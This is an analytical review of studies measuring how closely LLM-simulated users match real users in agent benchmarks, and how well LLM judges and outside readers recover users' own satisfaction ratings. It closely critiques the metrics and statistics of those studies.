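To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, the study combines six scores into a User-Sim Index (USI):

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

Each component runs from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean a closer match.

D1 to D4 cover behaviour. D1 is communication style, such as politeness and message length. D2 is how much information users give and how early. D3 covers clarification, including expressions of doubt and questions to the agent. D4 covers reactions associated with errors, namely emotion, accusations and changes of approach. Each is an average over several measures, and each measure compares the simulator's average M with the human average H:

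Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bins by difficulty, calculate the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's. It is 100 × (1 − MAE), where MAE is the mean absolute error between the two sets of ratings after rescaling every question to run from 0 to 1.

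The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. Ratings make up only a sixth of the index, so a simulator can score high without rating conversations as people do. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest Eval score of all 31 simulators (78.3) but the lowest score for communication style (22.1). Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately.

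### How simulators behaved

The simulators were generally wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than people. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The participant typed only those, while GPT-4o, simulating the user, answered in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, the participant in eight. In another task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The participant bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested a different change the agent could make.

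Simulators also differed from one another. GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, expressed doubt in only 3.0% of its messages, but it expressed certainty in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people. This kind of training did not help overall, since the four specialised simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index.

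The evidence for D4 is weaker. Software counts matching words in all of the user's messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. It counts "instead" as a sign that the user has changed approach, but a customer might use the word just to explain an exchange. One participant quoted in the paper asks for the same luggage set "just in red instead". Zhou, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that D4 does not establish how users respond to particular errors.

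Asking a simulator to behave more like a person had mixed results. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The researchers tested one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work.

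### How far simulators inflated the agent's success

The agent passed 63.6% of tasks with real users. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%, and lower with the four specialised simulators. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that general-purpose simulators create an "easy mode", and they attribute the lower rates with specialised simulators to those simulators' difficulty following complex instructions.

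The same explanation could account for part of the human result. If a participant forgets to ask for the second of two exchanges, the agent can do everything the participant requests and still fail. GPT-5's screening should have removed the worst cases but probably didn't catch every omission. The 14-point gap therefore reflects both how demanding participants were as customers and how carefully they followed the script.

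A separate study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), suggests that simulated users make some tasks harder for an agent and others easier. It used GPT-4o as both agent and simulated customer on τ-bench's retail tasks, running each task five times. It then gave people 18 of these tasks, three at each success rate from 0% to 100%. With participants in the United States, the agent passed 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of those it had passed 60% of the time.

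Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose those tasks. An agent that truly succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so agents would tend to do better on another attempt at tasks chosen for five failures, even with the same simulator. This does not explain the drop on moderately difficult tasks. GPT-4o averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks with this simulator, so chance alone should have raised the 60% group's success rate.

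The agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent unchanged and found that its success rate on the retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Success rates also vary among human users, so simulators have no single human rate to match. On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Changing the mix of participants would therefore change the human baseline, including the 63.6% in the larger study.

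### How far simulators' ratings exceeded people's

Zhou, Sun and colleagues examine the ratings of one simulator, GPT-5.1, in detail. It rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did by 18% of the scale, or about 0.7 points on a scale of 1 to 5. It rated human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale. The possible answers were "no", "partially" and "yes", so that difference is slightly more than one step, and people's average must have been below "partially" even if GPT-5.1 always answered "yes". GPT-5.1's ratings for willingness to reuse the agent were also higher, by about a fifth of the scale, but it was slightly less likely to judge the task complete.

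The paper does not make clear which conversations GPT-5.1 rated. Under its definition of Eval, people and automatic evaluators score the same interactions, which would make GPT-5.1 an LLM judge of someone else's conversation, a use the next section covers. Elsewhere, the paper describes the scores as feedback from simulated users, which would mean GPT-5.1 rated its own conversations. If so, its higher scores may partly reflect easier conversations rather than more lenient scoring.

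The paper's main table gives Eval scores of at most 78.3 for simulators and 97.4 for people compared with one another. The two figures are probably not comparable, so the 97.4 may not mean that people almost reproduce each other's ratings. For simulators, the researchers computed the error for each task and then averaged. They do not explain how they computed the human figure, which does not seem to come from the same calculation.

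A score of 97.4 means an average difference of 2.6% of the scale. One step is 25% of the scale on a five-option question and 50% on a three-option question. So participants who had separate conversations with the agent would have had to give identical answers about 90% of the time or more, which would be remarkable for questions about smoothness and effort.

The table gives the human score as 97.4 ± 5.0 and labels the second number as the standard deviation across three batches of participants. But no score can exceed 100, so three scores that average 97.4 can have a standard deviation of at most about 4.5. Either the numbers contain an error or the researchers calculated this entry differently.

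The scores may be based on average ratings. Suppose one participant rates their conversations on two tasks 5 and 3, and another rates theirs 3 and 5. They differ by two points on each task, but both average 4. Comparing averages would hide most of this disagreement and give people a near-perfect score. Simulators might then be much closer to the real level of agreement between people than the scores of 78.3 for simulators and 97.4 for people suggest. The table also lacks a constant baseline like the ones discussed earlier, so readers cannot tell from it whether simulators' ratings track individual conversations at all.

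The finding that GPT-5.1 was too generous still holds despite these problems, because random disagreement between people tends to cancel out in an average. People also still rank above simulators overall. Without Eval, the index would be about 91.7 for people and 76.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

### The binary reward and participants' ratings

Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe τ-bench's reward as "orthogonal" to the quality people perceive. They use bar charts to compare answers to the eight survey questions after passed and failed conversations, and call the distributions nearly indistinguishable. They give no coefficient for any individual question on its original scale.

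The only reported coefficient is for task completion, with answers grouped into yes, no and prevented by policy. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.168. This association is weak, but it would be unlikely to arise by chance in 495 conversations (p ≈ 0.001, treating the conversations as independent), so "orthogonal" is slightly too strong a word for this question.

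The association seems to come mostly from refusals. Participants were no more likely to report success when the agent passed: they judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, but only about 67% of the passed ones. When participants said that a policy had prevented the task, the agent had passed in 81% of cases, compared with 63.6% overall. In the cases it passed, the agent was right to refuse, and the customer did not get what she wanted. The reward therefore records a success while the participant answers "no", and both results are consistent with what happened.

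The failed conversations that participants called successful are harder to interpret. A customer cannot see the database, so she may believe an agent that confirms the right exchange after entering the wrong one. A participant may have left out part of the instruction and then received everything she did ask for. The benchmark's answer may also be wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues note that a later audit found faults in the tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench, and that people and simulators faced the same tasks. Sharing the tasks helps when comparing the agent's success with people and with simulators, but a wrong answer key still creates disagreement between the reward and the participant. The study does not separate these causes, so the 70.6% does not measure how often users are mistaken or how often the reward is wrong.

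### Matching a population but missing the individual

The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index compares averages, so a simulator could score well while pursuing the wrong goals in individual conversations. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, using 351 real sessions in which people, unlike the τ-bench participants, pursued their own goals, working with agents on their own apps, games, designs and other projects. Six simulators replayed the sessions, starting from the real user's opening request in each.

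The researchers scored the simulators at three levels. They checked whether simulated users' reactions ranked nine agents in the same order as real users' reactions did. They also checked whether simulated users as a group behaved like real users, for example in how often they reported bugs. Finally, they checked whether each simulated user kept the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represented.

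| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Match to the population | Match to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' design, using Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Authors' design, using Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Authors' design, using Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench (successor to τ-bench) | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

MIMESIS-9B and the τ²-bench simulator matched the population equally well, but MIMESIS-9B was 13 points worse at representing individuals. The simulator using Luna was worse than both at matching the population but better than both at representing individuals. No simulator came first on all three measures.

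In one session, a user asked for a music app and then switched to an app for free calls. When the agent could not produce an installable version, the user replied "ok". The simulated user made the same switch, but after the refusal it asked for a calculator, which the real user never mentioned. Asking for a new product is ordinary behaviour, so it may not stand out in a comparison of averages.

Another example from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues is less convincing. A real user who wanted a YouTube channel chose alternate history as its topic, while the simulated user chose internet mysteries. This replay got full marks on two existing measures of whether a simulator keeps to its goal, but an LLM judge they used classified it as major drift. However, the real user had asked the agent for ideas and picked one he liked. A user who was offered different ideas could reasonably pick a different topic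 and still have the same goal.

The researchers also tested the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index by deliberately creating faulty simulators, such as ones that approved broken work or favoured a particular agent. They measured how often the index scored a group of normal replays higher than a group of only faulty ones. For five kinds of fault, it did so between 55% and 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers' own measures did better on most but not all of these faults. Cutting conversations short could improve their population scores, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real users did.

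The faults were not always easy for people to see either. When human raters tried to pick the faulty replay from a pair, they scored 56% on average, with half credit when they were unsure. Language models did much of the scoring, and the real users gave no satisfaction ratings, so the study is evidence about how faithfully simulators behave rather than how accurately they rate.

One example shows how simulated approval can mislead. A simulated user asked two agents for a YouTube logo and banner. The first agent delivered image files. The second delivered only text prompts for the user to paste into another image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

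## Can an outside person or a language model recover a user's rating from the record?

Asking users for ratings is expensive and interrupts what they are doing, so researchers often have another person or an LLM read the record and judge how satisfied the user was.

In three studies from 2026, LLM judges recovered participants' ratings only weakly. The best rank correlation was 0.38 for professionals' work sessions and 0.32 for conversations between strangers. For personalised research reports, four judges did no better than a rule that always gives the same answer. None of these studies tested whether outside people would do better on the same material. Two studies of human readers measured how outsiders agree with one another or with experts, but had no ratings from the participants.

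### How well human readers agree with one another

Outside readers' scores can't track a participant's rating if they are mostly chance. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the reliability of outside readers in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* They used 200 written conversations from ReDial, a dataset in which one person looks for a film and another recommends some. Crowd workers read the conversations and rated 18 qualities, including satisfaction, trust and humanness, on a five-point scale. The workers were instructed to take the perspective of the person looking for a film. After quality checks, 1,053 sets of ratings from 117 workers remained, or about five per conversation.

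The analysis divides the variation in ratings into three parts. One comes from differences between conversations (σ²_c), one from some raters being stricter than others (σ²_r), and one from everything else (σ²_e). The reliability of an average over k raters is then

σ²_c / (σ²_c + (σ²_r + σ²_e) / k).

| Quality | One rater | Average of about five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
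| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Novelty | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

These reliabilities limit how closely an outsider's ratings can correlate with participants' own, because the random part of an outsider's rating can't correlate with what the participant felt. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability. For satisfaction, that is about 0.55 for one randomly chosen rater and 0.83 for an average of five. For humanness, it is about 0.35 and 0.64. The actual correlation with participants' ratings could be much lower.

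Adding raters improves reliability, but some qualities need many raters. Müller and colleagues follow a guideline under which reliability above 0.75 is good. By the formula above, reaching that level would take about seven raters per conversation for satisfaction and about 22 for humanness. Müller and colleagues recommend treating an LLM judge as one more rater, whose scores also need averaging and validation.

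One part of the analysis looks wrong. In a simpler model that doesn't separate raters' strictness from other error, reliability was exactly zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues attribute the zeros to differences in strictness. But the simpler model only moves those differences into the error term, so the share of variation due to the conversation should stay about the same. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that also counts differences in strictness as disagreement, was between 0.14 and 0.28, close to the figures for one rater. The zeros therefore more likely come from a problem in fitting the model than from readers being unable to tell the conversations apart.

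The study also found that readers hardly distinguished some of the qualities. Thirteen of the 18 fell into three groups of closely correlated ratings. For example, readers who thought the user was satisfied also tended to think the user trusted the recommender and would use it again. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, meaning that one overall impression influences the answers to separate questions.

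Outside readers may be at fault for rating different qualities alike, but participants' own ratings of those qualities might be just as closely correlated. Someone who gets a good recommendation, for example, has reason to trust the person who made it. In HALIE's metaphor task, users' average ratings of helpfulness and satisfaction were also closely correlated.

The five qualities that stayed separate were humanness, rapport, adequacy of the interaction, novelty and explainability. They include the four with the lowest reliability. Noisy ratings correlate weakly with everything, so noise may explain some of this apparent independence.

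Müller and colleagues measured only how much outside readers agreed with each other. The participants in the conversations gave no ratings, so the study can't show whether the readers judged the participants' opinions correctly. In addition, both speakers were human, which may matter for a question about humanness.

### What the user's next message adds

The user's next message often contains a clue to their opinion of a reply. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested how much seeing that message changes outside ratings in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*. They had crowd workers score 100 recommendations from ReDial from 0 to 100 for relevance, usefulness, interest and quality of explanation. Some workers saw only the user's request and the reply, while others also saw the user's next message. Three workers scored each reply in each condition.

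Workers scored usefulness lower when they could see the user's next message. The median fell from 70 to 56, and the drop in the mean was statistically significant. A film can fit a request perfectly and still be useless to a user who has already seen it, and workers could learn that the user had seen it only from the next message. Without that message, they scored usefulness much as they scored relevance. The median score for interest rose from 37 to 50 with the next message.

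The correlation between workers' usefulness scores and a separate set of satisfaction ratings also rose, from 0.55 without the next message to 0.66 with it. However, two experts supplied those ratings, so the rise doesn't show that the workers' scores got closer to the users' own. With only 100 replies, a rise of this size could also be due to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo did the same task and showed no gain (0.45 without the next message and 0.41 with it), but it is several generations old.

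Siro and colleagues also conclude that the next message helps workers agree when a request is ambiguous or complex, but the evidence for this is weak. They took the half of the replies on which workers disagreed most without the next message, about 50 for each quality. Once other workers had seen the next message, between 18 and 25 of these replies, depending on the quality, moved into the half with less disagreement. If disagreement were random, about 25 would have moved. Across all 100 replies, agreement beyond chance fell with the next message, from 0.70 to 0.57 for relevance and from 0.59 to 0.56 for usefulness.

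Even so, the drop in usefulness scores suggests that where the record stops matters. Wang and colleagues' generic judge, for example, scored each response without the user's reaction to it. But a longer record helps only if the user puts the reaction into words. If the airline traveller typed her booking code again without comment, a reader would have to infer her annoyance from the repetition.

### Professionals rating their own work sessions

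In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) compared models' predictions with the ratings of people doing their own work. They recruited 50 professionals from 40 occupations, including architects, lawyers and sound designers. Each brought a real problem from their job to two sessions of about an hour. Most used Claude Sonnet 5.5, and they could add other AI tools if their work called for them. The sessions produced 115 hours of screen recordings, which the researchers divided into 508 steps, such as drafting a design brief or finding sound effects.

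After each session, the participants rated the steps from 1 to 5 for overall collaboration experience and output quality. Six models then predicted these ratings from the recording of each step. The prompt listed seven points to consider, including whether the agent understood the task, saved effort and let the person redirect it, and the participants' questionnaire covered the same seven. Because the models and the participants answered nearly the same question on the same scale, this is a better test of perspective than most of HALIE's comparisons.

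One architect's answers show how hard it can be to recover a user's rating. The architect gave a step 4 out of 5 for collaboration, but only 2 for how smoothly the interaction went and 3 for control over the agent. In the written explanation, the architect remarked that Claude "Added extra things also that were not questioned." It is hard to tell whether this is praise or a complaint, and a model that sees only the recording doesn't have the explanation.

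Other ratings look easier to recover. A sound designer uploaded a promotional video for Claude to analyse and waited almost 20 minutes for an analysis that timed out, then another 10 for an analysis of a fragment. The designer gave the step a rating of 1 for both collaboration and output. An outside reader could have guessed from the delays that the step went badly.

Such cases were rare. Of the 435 collaboration ratings, 54.9% were 5, 29.7% were 4, and 15.3% were 3 or lower. The table compares the models' predictions of collaboration ratings, made from video alone, with a baseline that always predicts the most common rating, 5.

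| | Mean absolute error | Within one point | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 5 | 0.682 | 85.4% | undefined |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.685 | 85.0% | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.800 | 81.9% | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.858 | 86.5% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.898 | 81.4% | 0.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.945 | 84.1% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.194 | 63.4% | 0.13 |

No model had a lower error than the constant prediction. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched it by scoring much like Judge A in the earlier example. Its average prediction was 4.83 for steps that participants rated 1 and 4.95 for steps they rated 5.

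GPT-6 Astra had the best rank correlation of any model but the second-worst error. Its predictions were about a full point too low on average for steps that participants rated 5, which made up most of the data. Because it ordered the steps best, it would still be more useful than Gemini 3.1 Pro for finding sessions that went wrong, despite its higher error.

A correlation of 0.38 is still weak, even allowing for the crowding of ratings at the top of the scale. On this distribution, a judge that recognised every step rated 3 or lower but could not tell a 4 from a 5 would have a rank correlation of about 0.70. If it answered 3 for those steps and 5 for the rest, its mean absolute error would be about 0.37.

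The results for output quality were similar. Always answering 5 gave an error of 0.735, lower than the 0.764 of the best model working from video. GPT-6 Astra again had the highest rank correlation, at 0.35.

### Why the models' scores are hard to compare

The models did not all rate the same steps. Because of cost, Hayati and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 276 steps, while the collaboration task had 350 clips. Its correlation also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The researchers reran the comparison on a common set of cases for a different task, predicting what participants did with the agent's work, but not for the ratings. Some of GPT-6 Astra's lead may therefore come from which steps it received.

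Claude's subset was smaller and deliberately over-represented low ratings. Of its 78 steps, 30 were rated 5 and 48 were rated lower. (The researchers describe the 48 as all the steps rated 1 to 4, but participants gave 196 such ratings, so one of the counts must be wrong or refer to an earlier version of the data.) If the lower ratings had the same mix as in the full dataset, always answering 5 would give an error of about 0.92 on this subset, and always answering 4 would give about 0.69. Claude's error of 0.858 falls between the two and is not comparable with the 0.682 in the table.

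The models also received different inputs. The Gemini models can process video directly, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude received still frames sampled from it. A pause of several minutes, or a participant repeatedly undoing the agent's changes, might be less obvious in still frames.

### What chats and workflow graphs changed

Hayati and colleagues also gave the models the chat log and a workflow graph, which listed the person's and the agent's actions in order with a short description of each. The next table shows the rank correlation, then the mean absolute error, for predictions of collaboration ratings.

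| Input | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.08 / 0.685 | 0.01 / 0.800 | 0.38 / 0.945 |
| Chat | 0.08 / 0.992 | 0.09 / 0.892 | 0.11 / 1.246 |
| Graph | 0.27 / 0.632 | 0.28 / 0.607 | not reported |
| Video, graph and chat | 0.26 / 0.609 | 0.30 / 0.589 | 0.26 / 0.740 |

The chat alone was a poor guide to a user's rating. This fits how participants worked, since they often used the agent's output in other software. For example, an architect may rebuild half of a floor plan by hand and never mention it in the chat.

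The graphs helped both Gemini models a lot, bringing their errors below 0.682, the error for always answering 5. Always answering 5 outperformed every model when the models predicted from video, but Hayati and colleagues state this result without limiting it to video. They don't report a separate baseline for the settings with graphs, where the set of steps may have been slightly different.

The errors at each rating suggest that the improvement is real. With all three inputs, Gemini 3.8 Flash was off by 1.98 points on steps rated 1 or 2, by 1.79 on steps rated 3, by 0.92 on steps rated 4 and by 0.05 on steps rated 5. Always answering 5 is off by at least 3 points on steps rated 1 or 2, by 2 on steps rated 3 and by 1 on steps rated 4, so it does better than Flash only on steps rated 5. It would have the lower overall error only if the steps included far more 5s than the full dataset does.

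However, the graphs contain more than an ordinary record would. Claude drafted them, but the drafts had so many errors that the research team largely rebuilt them by hand, using the recordings, chats, files and transcripts of participants thinking aloud. The team also asked participants about anything still unclear. Some of the resulting descriptions include the participant's opinion. In one graph, a video producer's action is to "Judge the clip's audio unusable and abandon it", which gives a model information about the rating it is supposed to predict. A deployed system would not have such a graph unless someone made one.

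Even with this help, the Gemini models' correlations stayed at or below about 0.30. Hayati and colleagues found a correlation of nearly the same size, −0.24, between participants' collaboration ratings and a simple ratio: the number of points where a workflow split into parallel activities, divided by the number of links in the graph. People tended to be less satisfied when more activities ran in parallel. These results don't establish that counting is as good as using a model, because they may use different units. The researchers describe the ratio as a property of a workflow, while the models rated single steps. But the results are a reason to compare LLM judges with simple statistics of the record as well as with a constant.

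The models were much better at classifying whether participants had adopted, modified or rejected the agent's output, when they could see the participant's reaction, than at predicting ratings. On a common set of 279 cases, GPT-6 Astra got an average F-score of 0.71 over the three classes, followed by Claude at 0.70 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.67. Always answering "adopt" gave 0.27 on the full set. The scores for behaviour and for ratings use different measures, but the contrast suggests that the models' difficulty with ratings was not due only to failing to follow the recording. Adoption does not reliably indicate a high rating, because a person may adopt an output simply because time is running out.

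Human annotators in this study labelled how participants used the agent's output, but no outside person tried to predict the participants' satisfaction ratings. It is therefore unknown whether a person who watched the same clips would have predicted them better than GPT-6 Astra.

Participants also had more information than the models. They rated the steps after the session had ended, while each model saw only the step it was rating. If a floor plan looked fine in step 3 and caused trouble in step 5, the architect could take that into account when rating step 3, but the model could not.

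### Ratings of personalised research reports

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built to write research reports for individual scientists. The tool infers a profile of the user from papers the user selects and suggests actions, such as adding a section on metrics. It then writes a report that follows the actions the user approves.

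The researchers first ran a conventional offline evaluation with simulated users and an LLM judge. The tool scored best on three of five measures of report quality. They then watched 21 computer scientists use it in 90-minute interviews. The participants liked 73% of the profile statements, suggested actions and parts of reports that carried out those actions. From the other 27%, the researchers identified nine common complaints, none of which their offline measures covered. For instance, some profiles described the user's field in the wrong terms, and some suggested actions were too narrow.

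They next tested whether LLM judges could have caught these problems if told what to look for. For each complaint, they matched each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one chosen at random and the other the most similar in style. Four judges saw the same papers and other context as the user, along with a definition of the problem and six examples, and predicted whether the user had liked each output.

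Users liked two thirds of the outputs, so always predicting "liked" was right about 67% of the time. None of the judges did significantly better. Changing the number of examples made little difference.

The test was deliberately made hard by pairing disliked outputs with liked ones that closely resembled them, which removed easy clues. A judge might do better on outputs as they normally occur, but the baseline would also be higher, because always predicting "liked" would be right 73% of the time.

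The judges may also have had useful information that the study was too small to detect. About 280 of the 1,044 judgements were unfavourable, or roughly 30 for each complaint if they were evenly spread. Adding two liked outputs for each unfavourable one gives about 90 cases per complaint. If the researchers tested each complaint separately, a judge that was right 75% of the time would not have reached significance after their correction for multiple tests. The study can rule out large advantages over the constant more confidently than small ones.

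Some of the users' reasons were also outside the record. A few users rejected a suggested action because they did not trust the tool to carry it out. Whether a profile statement is true of a user's research can depend on work not in the five papers they supplied. An outside person or a language model would have trouble recovering either kind of reason from the record.

### Conversations between strangers

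Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) used far more conversations in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*. These came from CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations in which two strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then filled in a long survey. The researchers combined survey answers about matters such as enjoyment and conversation quality into a single success score for each of 1,636 conversations.

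Four fairly small open models rated the success of these conversations from 0 to 10, using either transcripts or audio. The highest rank correlation with the speakers' score was 0.32, from Phi-4-Multimodal, which summarised the audio before rating the conversation. The highest from transcripts was 0.28, and one model reached only 0.09 with audio. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the best of several prompts for each model and input, chosen on the same conversations.

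The judges could distinguish the most successful conversations from the least successful. Across all pairings of the 91 most successful conversations with the 35 least successful, the best judges gave the more successful one the higher score over 90% of the time. However, always choosing the longer transcript was right 83% of the time.

Of the conversations, 92% fell between the two extreme groups. When the researchers paired any conversations that differed by more than 0.1 on the speakers' 0-to-1 scale, the best judge was right 66% of the time, compared with 61% for choosing the longer transcript. Showing a judge both conversations at once and asking which was better did not help much, and two of the models chose whichever came first about 90% of the time.

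An LLM judge's reported accuracy depends on how extreme the test cases are. A judge can be over 90% accurate on a validation set of obvious successes and failures, even if it does little better than a word count on a typical pair.

The CANDOR speakers were all people talking for its own sake, so the results may not apply to someone getting help from an assistant. Züfle and colleagues also tested the judges on 200 phone calls about booking or changing a flight, in which the caller spoke to one of four AI systems or a human agent. But outside raters scored these calls, so this part of the study does not test whether the judges can recover the callers' own ratings.

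It does include a human comparison, but only with other outsiders. Raters agreed on which call had gone better in 84% of pairs, while the best judge matched the raters' majority in 65%, the same as always choosing the shorter call. Longer conversations were more successful among the strangers, but shorter ones were more successful for the flights. Length is therefore as ambiguous as HALIE's query counts, and a judge that had learned to reward it from one kind of conversation would be wrong about the other.

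Züfle and colleagues also propose putting different judges on the same scale by adjusting their scores to match the spread of human scores. This adjustment does not change how each judge ranks the conversations, so it cannot improve a correlation of 0.32.

### How much better a judge could do

In all three comparisons, researchers used existing models with instructions and at most a few examples. Balepur and colleagues suggest that training a judge on more user ratings might work better. The gain from workflow graphs suggests that better information can raise accuracy, even if part of it came from the participants' own comments. These results are therefore weak evidence that a user's rating can't be recovered from the record.

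Nobody knows the highest correlation that outside scores could reach with participants' own ratings. A perfect correlation would be impossible if those ratings were partly random. For example, if a professional would have rated the same session 4 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, no reader could predict the difference. The studies did not report having people rate the same session twice, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from such noise.

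Recovering individual ratings is also harder than ranking agents, which is what many benchmarks do. Most participants in the study by Hayati and colleagues used the same version of Claude, so the models had to detect differences in a person's satisfaction between steps with the same agent. A benchmark usually compares different agents' average scores over many sessions. Random errors tend to cancel in those averages, so a judge whose scores correlate weakly with users' ratings of individual sessions might still rank the agents correctly.

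A judge's scores could be used to compare agents only if its errors did not favour some agents over others. A judge that gives long answers higher scores will keep favouring a wordy agent no matter how many sessions it scores. To test for such bias, researchers would need ratings from people who had used several agents, along with scores from outside people and LLM judges for the same sessions. Asking some participants to rate their sessions a second time would show how closely any judge could be expected to match their first ratings.

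## Why do the scores differ, and how much of the difference is measurement noise?

When an outsider's scores correlate weakly with users' ratings, the outsider may be missing something that mattered to the users, or the ratings may be partly random. Randomness could explain much of the disagreement between users and a single outside reader. It doesn't explain a consistent gap between the two groups' averages well, because random errors tend to cancel in an average. Each of the other possible causes predicts a different pattern in the ratings, so researchers can test for them.

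### What the user knows

Users often have a goal or a background that never appears in the record. If this explains the gap, outsiders should come closer to the user's rating once they learn the missing facts.

*Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) gives an example from an experiment in which people described an event and others guessed how the writer had felt. One person wrote, "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt". Most readers inferred sadness, but the writer was proud. Readers who inferred sadness also assumed that the writer had little control over events, whereas pride went with a feeling of being in control.

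*Understanding Annotator Perception* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) measured how often readers correctly infer a writer's own ratings from a review. The writers of 1,400 reviews of expensive purchases had rated their own emotions, their view of the experience (such as how pleasant it was and who was responsible for it) and their intentions to recommend the product or buy it again. The researchers trained 365 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate the same things from the text alone. Two workers rated each review, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

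The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.47 for the writers' intentions. Readers did worse on most questions about how the writers saw the experience. They did fairly well on pleasantness, fairness and whether the purchase had served the writer's goals, and worst on how far circumstances were responsible. They were also more likely to leave a question blank if it was about the responsibility of other people or circumstances. Readers can usually tell from a review whether the buyer was happy, but they may not be able to tell who or what the buyer held responsible.

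These results are direct evidence that readers misjudge writers, but missing information may be only part of the reason. A small language model trained on the writers' ratings predicted how pleasant they had found the experience with an F-score of 0.74. Models trained on the readers' ratings predicted those ratings with an F-score of at most 0.58. The reviews therefore contained a good deal of information about the writers' own ratings, and the readers may have used it inconsistently. The comparison is loose, however, because the writers described distinctly good and bad experiences, which may have made their ratings easier to classify.

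Reviewers also write to tell strangers about an experience. People type to an assistant to get something done, so a transcript may reveal less than a review does about what the writer thought of the experience.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, found a similar mixture of causes. They asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then had six strangers and five LLMs label each post. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Many of the posts that outsiders misjudged came from Reddit discussions that the outsiders could not see in full. Strangers who shared the author's age group, gender and race did slightly better than others, with an average F-score of 0.32 compared with 0.28. Both findings suggest that context and background matter. But the LLMs scored 0.40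 with the same screenshots, so the human readers must also have missed clues in the screenshots themselves.

People's feelings may be easier to read from a record when they care about the subject. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, compared speakers' reports of their own emotions with predictions from models trained on observers' labels of speech. Agreement was about 0.3 for how positive the speakers felt and close to zero for activation (how calm or excited they felt). When the content was personally significant to the speaker, agreement on positive feeling rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. Participants who play an assigned role may therefore be harder to read than people with a real problem.

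### Judging one's own searches

The closest evidence about users of a computer system comes from web search. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, asked paid assessors to contribute queries from their own search histories. In six experiments, the owner of each query and up to five other assessors saw the same two lists of ten results side by side. All were told to pick the side they would prefer if they were the user issuing the query. Nobody was told which queries were their own, although owners could recognise them.

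In five of the experiments, the researchers made one list worse on purpose, for example by deleting the third word from queries of at least five words before searching. They scored each choice +1 for the better list, −1 for the worse one and 0 for no preference. Owners had higher average scores than the others in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three, but it was always small, ranging from 0.003 to 0.049 points.

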